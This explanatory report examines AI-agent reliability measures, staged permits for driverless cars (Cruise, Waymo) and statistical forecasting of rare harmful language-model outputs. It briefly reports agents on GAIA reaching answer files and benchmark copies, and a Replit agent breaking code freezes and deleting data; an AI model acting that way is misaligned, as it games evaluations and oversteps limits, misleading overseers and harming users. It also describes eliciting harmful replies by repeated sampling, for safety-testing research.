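The good results with broken tools may partly reflect an easy test. The team introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, but the published procedure gives each affected call up to three retries, with 30%, 50% and 70% chances of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls still fail after retrying. An hour-long outage of a retailer's payment system would be a harder test for its agent.

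### How far reliability lags behind accuracy

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The different qualities improve unevenly, as a comparison of the tracker's least and most accurate agents shows.

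| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 67% | 99% |

The less accurate agent scores well for consistency, presumably because it fails most tasks on every run. Across the study, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

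Accuracy has improved more than reliability, but how much more depends on how one measures progress. Between the two agents in the table, accuracy rises by 63 percentage points and reliability by 0.16. In terms of distance from a perfect score, the failure rate falls by a factor of about four and the shortfall in reliability by a factor of about two, so reliability still lags, but by less. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, which favours measuring the distance from a perfect score. They also note that agents would be fully reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to.

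Newer models may be more consistent than those on the tracker, which in late November 2026 still listed the same 15 agents, the latest from May. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran some later models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, then estimated their average chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. GPT-5.2, which the Princeton team also tested, succeeded in 46% of single runs but had a 12% chance of 20 straight successes. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%, so its chance of 20 straight successes was about four-fifths of its single-run rate, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5.2.

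That is a large gain in consistency within a year, and it weakens the case that consistency hardly improves between generations. But not every recent model shows this gain. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, but its average chance of 20 successes in a row was 18%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated tests in which agents succeeded at least once on 24 tasks, but every time on only 12 of them. Average scores barely changed between the recorded runs and the repeats because improvements on some tasks cancelled declines on others, so the agents would have looked stable to anyone comparing only the averages.

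### Whether an agent can flag its own mistakes

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but most models were still severely overconfident in the customer-service tests.

A calibrated agent can still be unable to tell which tasks it got wrong. If it reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which cases to check. The Princeton team also measured discrimination, the chance that an agent reports higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

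Discrimination generally improved in newer models on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Even on the customer-service tasks, most models' discrimination remained too weak to be of much use. When the team kept only the answers in which an agent was most confident, accuracy was usually no higher than if the team had chosen answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

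This is a problem for a retailer that wants its agent to refer doubtful refunds to an employee. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 requests and refers the 2,000 requests it is least confident about. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, employees will see only about 200 of the mistakes, and the agent will act on the other 800. The agents in the Princeton tests also rated their confidence only after completing the task. A retailer would need the rating before paying the refund, when it might be less accurate.

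The predictability score that enters the overall reliability average gives too little weight to this weakness. It is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence scores

1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84

The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.81, so it would have done better by giving the same answer every time. An agent with 90% accuracy could score 0.91 this way, even if it couldn't identify any of its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one clearly rises with accuracy.

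### Severe harm and the overall score

The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. Examples of violations are refunding the wrong amount and changing a booking without permission. A violation of low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

An agent that does severe harm in 1% of runs, and otherwise breaks no rules, scores

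1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 1%, since 0.04 × 0.25 and 0.01 × 1 both equal 0.01. On 10,000 refunds a month, the first agent would cause 400 minor incidents and the second 100 severe ones. The scale treats severe harm as only four times as bad as minor harm, although deleting a company's data can cost thousands of times as much as a small overpayment.

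The Princeton team keeps safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide such rare disasters. Including it could even raise a dangerous agent's score. If an agent averages 0.85 across consistency, robustness and predictability, adding a safety score of 0.99 with equal weight would raise its overall score to 0.885. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a separate condition, so good results elsewhere can't make up for failing it. Aviation regulators likewise set a separate target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

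Recent models break far fewer rules than earlier ones, and most violations in the tests were of low or medium severity. However, these safety results depend on GPT-4o's ratings, which can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen. The team plans to check such ratings against human judgement in later work.

### Higher autonomy, higher requirements

Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from an agent as its autonomy increases. They argue that coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because programmers usually review a suggestion before using it. The retailer might therefore let an agent draft refunds at its current reliability, but require higher reliability before letting it send small refunds, and higher still before removing the limit on refund size.

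The study suggests setting minimum scores for consistency and safety before an organisation moves an agent from a trial into real use, but doesn't specify them. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues give a rough range for accuracy instead. They think an agent that acts alone in high-stakes work needs to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the unpredictability of its remaining errors stops mattering. For the retailer, that range runs from ten mistakes a month to one every ten months. By the rule of three, supporting the lower figure takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, and the higher one about 300,000.

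*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) turns the idea of minimum scores into a procedure for financial firms. It keeps the reliability measures separate and requires testers to set a minimum for each before they run the tests. Otherwise, a manager who has seen the results might choose a minimum that the agent happens to meet. Separate minimums also avoid the weakness of the OECD's most-aspects rule, since handling broken tools well cannot make up for issuing refunds inconsistently.

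If agents must meet minimum scores, developers could tune them to do well on the measures without fixing the faults that cause their failures, and companies could use good scores to justify releasing agents too early. Rabanser and colleagues therefore regard reliability scores as a supplement to human oversight, trials in isolated systems and monitoring after release.

### Would a capable enough agent need separate tests?

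Critics could object that agents will become reliable as they improve, without separate work on reliability. An agent that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. If accuracy is approaching 100%, separate measures of reliability may be useful for only a few years.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but think it matters little in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. They add that researchers keep making harder benchmarks as agents improve. In the meantime, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to supervise.

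The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing when a company gives an agent a fixed job, because the retailer's ordinary refunds don't become more difficult when researchers write a new test. An agent could remain unreliable on the latest benchmark and still get nearly all of those refunds right, in which case measuring its consistency would add little. The objection is therefore stronger for narrow, repetitive work than for an assistant that may receive any request.

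However, even when an agent is very accurate at narrow work, evaluators still need to examine its remaining failures, because a few of them may do serious harm. The objection also assumes that accuracy has been measured correctly, which is difficult when the test contains mistakes or the agent can find the answers.

Both problems occurred in the Princeton study. When the team removed the faulty airline tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost every agent. Agents had looked overconfident when a wrong answer key marked their correct solutions as failures. On GAIA, agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The team closed these routes before producing the final results. A retailer that grades its agent against old refund decisions also has a faulty answer key, because some of those decisions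 were wrong.

### Failures that the tests would miss

The customer-service results come from 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost 4% of an agent's accuracy. The team used only one agent design for each benchmark. The same model might be more reliable if its software checked every refund against the original payment, or less reliable if its software gave it too many tools. The team also turned off random sampling, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in products that use random sampling.

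The altered wordings and formats test agents on small variations of known tasks. This is useful for a retailer whose customers describe the same broken lamp in different ways, but it doesn't add rare cases such as the gift-card refund. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks, so a high robustness score is no evidence that an agent can avoid being fooled by forged photographs.

Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. An agent that caused a disaster once in 10,000 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of causing one in those 130. Repeating the same tasks adds little independent evidence, so even an agent that passed all 26 every time could fail on up to about 11% of other requests, assuming the tasks were a random sample of real ones.

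Rabanser and colleagues say their kind of testing could have revealed the Replit agent's weakness before release. They would have looked for irreversible actions and checked whether the ban on deleting data held when reworded. This is plausible because the agent broke Lemkin's freezes more than once within days, so a few dozen trials would probably have exposed the problem. But the trials would have needed a freeze and a live database that the agent could change, which neither Princeton benchmark has.

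## Self-driving cars, their permits and rare events on the road

Driving has the longest record of grading automation and permitting it in stages. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, under permits that their operators had to earn at each stage. Some of their failures appeared only after regulators had let them operate without a human driver, so they provide evidence that laboratory tests of agents cannot.

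### What the SAE levels grade

People who talk about "levels" of self-driving usually mean a scale from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features by how they divide the work between the person and the system. It is the current edition of a standard known as J3016, which first appeared in 2014.

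| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or briefly intervenes | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving under limited conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
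| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving under limited conditions, and stops safely if it can't go on | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

The biggest change in responsibility comes between levels 2 and 3, when the system takes over watching the road from the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a level 2 feature that steers and keeps its distance in a freeway traffic jam. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take control, with or without a warning.

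The levels describe how much of the driving a system does without a person, not how well it drives. A level 4 taxi that crashed every week would still be level 4, because it does all the driving and needs nobody to take over. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, classifies its own system as level 4, and that classification was still correct when its cars drove past stopped school buses.

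The SAE standard's vocabulary can also mislead. When a level 4 car gets into trouble, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that this only means a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option, and that safety is outside the standard's stated scope (Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). Google DeepMind's autonomy levels are adapted from the SAE scale but add an estimate of the capability each level needs.

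### Operating conditions

A level 4 system may drive alone only under certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* defines the term as when and where a feature is designed to function. The conditions can include particular streets, speeds, weather and times of day.

A shuttle that circles a campus at 10 mph in dry weather and a taxi that covers San Francisco day and night can both be level 4. Someone deciding whether to permit them would learn more from the conditions each can drive in than from their shared level. The retailer could list similar conditions for its refund agent: claims under $100, one payment card, one message from the customer.

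Some conditions are easier to enforce than others. A rule that keeps a car inside a city boundary is fairly dependable, because the car can compare its position with a map. A rule against driving on flooded roads works only if the car can detect a flood, and a car that drives into floods may do so because it can't detect them.

### California's stages of permission

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) summarises the rules the state adopted in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver on board, then without one, before it may apply to the DMV for commercial deployment. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its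 hardware, software and operations are safe.

A company that wants to charge passengers needs a separate permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The CPUC's powers overlap with those of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has caused conflict. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to make driverless cars meet safety requirements before letting them expand there.

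The 2026 rules also let the DMV narrow a permit without withdrawing it. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed and operating area, and the weather in which it drives. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the operator must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog.

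Driving the required 50,000 miles without an injury crash is, by itself, weak evidence that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where it operates. At that rate, a car would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 15% chance. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

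The first 50,000 miles are even weaker evidence, because a safety driver can take over before a mistake becomes a crash. Like the retailer's record of approved refunds, they reflect the combined performance of the system and its supervisor. Most of the argument for letting a car drive alone therefore has to come from the safety case, including simulations, closed-track tests and the company's procedures.

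### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety through test driving alone. They started with the record of human drivers in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

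The rest follows from the rule of three. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, its 95% upper bound equals the human rate when

3/n = 1.09/100,000,000

so n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

If one death occurs in n miles of testing, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 4.74/n instead of the 3/n for no deaths, which raises the required distance to 435 million miles.

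Showing that self-driving cars are safer than people takes far more driving if they are only somewhat safer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 43.6. The fleet's total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the gap of 10.9 deaths is 1.65 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The paper objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters most for fleets that are much safer than people. A fleet with no deaths would need about 344 million miles to put the upper bound on its death rate 20% below the human rate.

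Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Earlier in the year, Waymo said they were driving more than 4 million miles a week, so they probably passed 275 million in early July.

Waymo may still not have passed RAND's test, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo's published comparison groups fatal crashes with serious injuries, so its totals don't establish how many were fatal. RAND's death rate for human drivers also covers the whole country, including rural roads and freeways. If deaths are rarer on the city streets where Waymo does most of its driving, a fair test would need more than 275 million miles.

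The calculation also assumes that the same software drove every mile. Waymo changes its software regularly, and a new release can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in earlier miles.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a dilemma. Cars allowed on the road early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a crash caused by unready technology might provoke enough anger to stop the industry. RAND did not conclude that the cars should stay off the road until they had driven enough test miles.

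### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, came close to that second outcome in October 2023. It had reached the last stage of permission, with the DMV's approval to drive without a safety driver and the CPUC's approval to charge for rides. City officials had complained that its cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the CPUC's latest approval, one of the cars had collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, and the DMV had asked Cruise to scale back.

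On the night of 2 October, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal in front of a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan. Koopman reconstructed what followed from the engineering report that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | What the Cruise car did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | Predicts that she will clear its lane, and keeps accelerating |
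| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic | Moves slightly to the right |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Does not brake |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Speeds up slightly |
| −0.25 | She is directly ahead | Commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | She is trapped underneath | Stops, then moves off again within a twentieth of a second |
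| 8.8 | She has been dragged about 20 feet | Comes to its final stop |

The car's software had lost track of the pedestrian as a person, but it detected something in the road, treated it as a possible person and rightly braked hard. The car then pulled over, as it was also designed to do. Pulling over gets a car out of the way of traffic after a minor side impact, but the pedestrian was under the wheels, and the car dragged her along the road at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet if a slipping wheel had not triggered a slowdown.

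The situation was unusual because another vehicle threw a person into the car's path, and she ended up under the car, where its body hid her from its laser sensors. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a camera on the left side throughout. The car briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them.

People disagree about how much to blame the car for the first impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review the affair, stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Koopman replies that a driverless car has to cope with other people's mistakes, and that braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane would have avoided contact. But the car would have had to react within 0.78 seconds, and many attentive people would probably have hit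 her too.

The dragging is much harder to excuse. The engineering firm Exponent, Cruise's other outside reviewer, found that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and checked before driving on. It also found no hardware or software failure, so every component could have passed its own test even though the design had no safe response to a person under the car. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again.

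The DMV and the highway patrol met Cruise the next day. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that Cruise showed them video ending at the first stop and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit because the company's cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the suspension also covered driverless testing, so Cruise lost both stages at which its cars could drive without a person on board.

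The second reason matters for any scheme of staged permission. A regulator that grants permission on limited evidence relies on the operator to report what goes wrong afterwards, and rare failures are the ones the regulator is least likely to discover otherwise. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

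### Waymo and the stopped school buses

The Cruise crash combined several unlikely events, but Waymo's cars made mistakes in a situation that occurs every school day. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

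Waymo had far more evidence than the permit rules require. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a single media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that, with so many miles accumulating, similar incidents had likely happened before.

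The fault came from a software update. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped correctly for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car. Each behaviour is sensible on its own, since a good driver waits for a school bus and makes room for one that is trying to pull out.

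None of the 100 million miles driven before August could have exposed this fault. The retailer would have the same problem if its supplier replaced the model behind the refund agent, because the earlier run of error-free refunds would no longer support the same bound on the error rate.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

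The Austin, Texas, school district had already documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. NHTSA asked in an email on 24 November whether Waymo had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about a software update, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update, which didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

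The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident that delays in the rollout cannot explain. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

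The car asked for help when it was uncertain, as people usually want an agent to do, but the person gave it the wrong answer. The retailer's employees could make the same mistake when an agent asks them about a doubtful refund. Five human drivers also passed that bus, which suggests why Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people do so before deciding on the recall.

Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the Austin district had counted 23 violations and was again asking Waymo to suspend service at school times. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most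 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and NHTSA has not made the total public.

Without the total number of incidents, it is hard to interpret the statement that most came after the update. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, or about 18 million miles, while Waymo drove more than 100 million miles between the update and the end of June. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the rate per mile would have dropped by nearly three-quarters, even though most incidents came after the update. The update may have greatly reduced the problem, though it didn't eliminate it.

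### Taking the cars off some roads

Waymo has responded differently to two other faults. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. The recall report, NHTSA (2026), covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for four years. Waymo had no permanent fix yet and meanwhile limited where and when the cars could operate, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026).

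In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. A November recall covers 4,488 cars and followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that there is still no final fix and that the cars are staying off all freeways.

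Keeping the cars off every freeway because of a few closed lanes rules out many safe trips, but it is a limit the cars can keep. They have trouble noticing that a lane is closed, so they couldn't be trusted to follow a rule against closed lanes, but they can tell from a map whether a road is a freeway.

This works when somebody already knows about the fault. Before the first car drove past a closure sign, neither Waymo nor a regulator had a particular reason to exclude freeways. A fault that appears once in ten million miles has about a 0.5% chance of turning up in a 50,000-mile test, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week will encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

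### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, it reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three.

The method is meant to make Waymo's crash rates comparable with those of human drivers. The human figures come from police reports and mileage records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo weights these figures toward the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of fault. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% that people never report to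 the police. It doesn't adjust the human rate for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

With only three serious crashes, chance could have made the record look too good, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for three events extends to about nine, and nine serious crashes would still be less than a sixth of the number for human drivers. Deaths are too rare for such a clear comparison over this distance. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three, so even a record with no deaths would barely distinguish the cars' safety from that of human drivers.

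The average also combines very different results, as the counts of crashes with an injury show.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's staff carried out the research behind these figures, but journals have reviewed the method and anyone can download the data. Outside critics mostly question how far the results extend. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

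Waymo acknowledges several limits of its comparison with human drivers. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about the roads where Waymo's cars entered construction zones. The cities it covers get little or no snow, and the method doesn't adjust for time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures whether Waymo's cars are safer than the current mix of human drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard. Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and it does not treat the comparison as proof that they are.

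Even with these limits, the reduction in serious crashes on city streets is too large to dismiss. The school-bus violations are also real, but the comparison doesn't count them because none caused a collision. If one of the cars had killed a student, Waymo's serious crashes would have risen from about three to four, and the reported reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

Keeping the cars off the road at school times, as Austin requested, would protect those students but could lead to more injuries in other crashes. Waymo has driven about 21 million miles in the city. If a fifth of those miles fell within school-bus hours, and passengers had travelled the same distance with human drivers instead, then by Waymo's own crash rates there would have been less than one extra serious crash and about 11 extra crashes with some injury. The district would have to weigh those injuries, spread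 across the city, against the chance that a car drives past a bus while a child is crossing.

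## Predicting language-model failures too rare to appear in tests

Popular language models receive billions of prompts a day, where a prompt is the text that a user or program gives a model. A fault that affects one prompt in ten million can therefore appear more than 100 times a day. By comparison, a driverless fleet may take weeks to encounter a fault that appears once in ten million miles.

Tests before release are small by comparison. They typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic. If one prompt in a million makes a model do something harmful, a random test of 3,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including such a prompt. The retailer, with 10,000 requests a month, would receive one about every eight years. But if the company that supplies its agent has 1,000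 customers of that size, together they will receive about ten a month, so the supplier can't dismiss the failure just because testers never found it.

By the rule of three, the supplier would need three million independent trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million, and someone would have to check every result.

A test may miss a failure even if it includes a prompt that can cause it, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For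 Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

If a test runs each prompt only once, a prompt that causes harm one time in 50 will usually pass, and so will one that causes harm one time in a billion. Jones and colleagues use the difference between such prompts to forecast failures that never appeared in the test.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The method starts with an estimate of each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. One way to estimate p is to collect many replies to the same prompt and count the bad ones. Another, which takes less compute, is to choose one particular bad reply and calculate its probability directly from the model, without generating anything.

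Most of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the next step is to see how quickly the maximum rises as the number of prompts grows. This is a problem for extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

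A higher score means a riskier prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many kinds of distribution, the theory predicts that the logarithm of this share falls in nearly a straight line among the highest scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve:

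ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Since a is negative, the score rises with n. Converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the line for a test of 1,000 prompts puts the worst prompt in 100 at one chance in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 at one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is based on the assumption that it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase.

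| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 |

Someone who ran this test once, with a single reply to each prompt, would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of seeing the behaviour. But according to the forecast, among 100,000 users, at least one will probably write a prompt that produces it one time in 60.

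The worst prompt isn't the whole risk. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. If the n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%.

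### How accurate the forecasts were

METR's 99% horizon also depends on extending a fitted curve, but Jones and colleagues could compare their extrapolations with actual results. They first tested for misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The researchers treated random sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts as the test, and forecast how bad the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

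For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the test and estimates the expected maximum from that curve. The many harmless prompts therefore determine the forecast for the few dangerous ones. The paper gives the average errors of both methods on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors.

| Forecast for misuse | Extreme-value method wrong by a factor of | Log-normal method wrong by a factor of |
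|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 320 |

The extreme-value forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. That share rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Some of these misses hardly matter because many of the probabilities were tiny, and a prompt that fails one time in a trillion is about as safe as one that fails one time in a billion.

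Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

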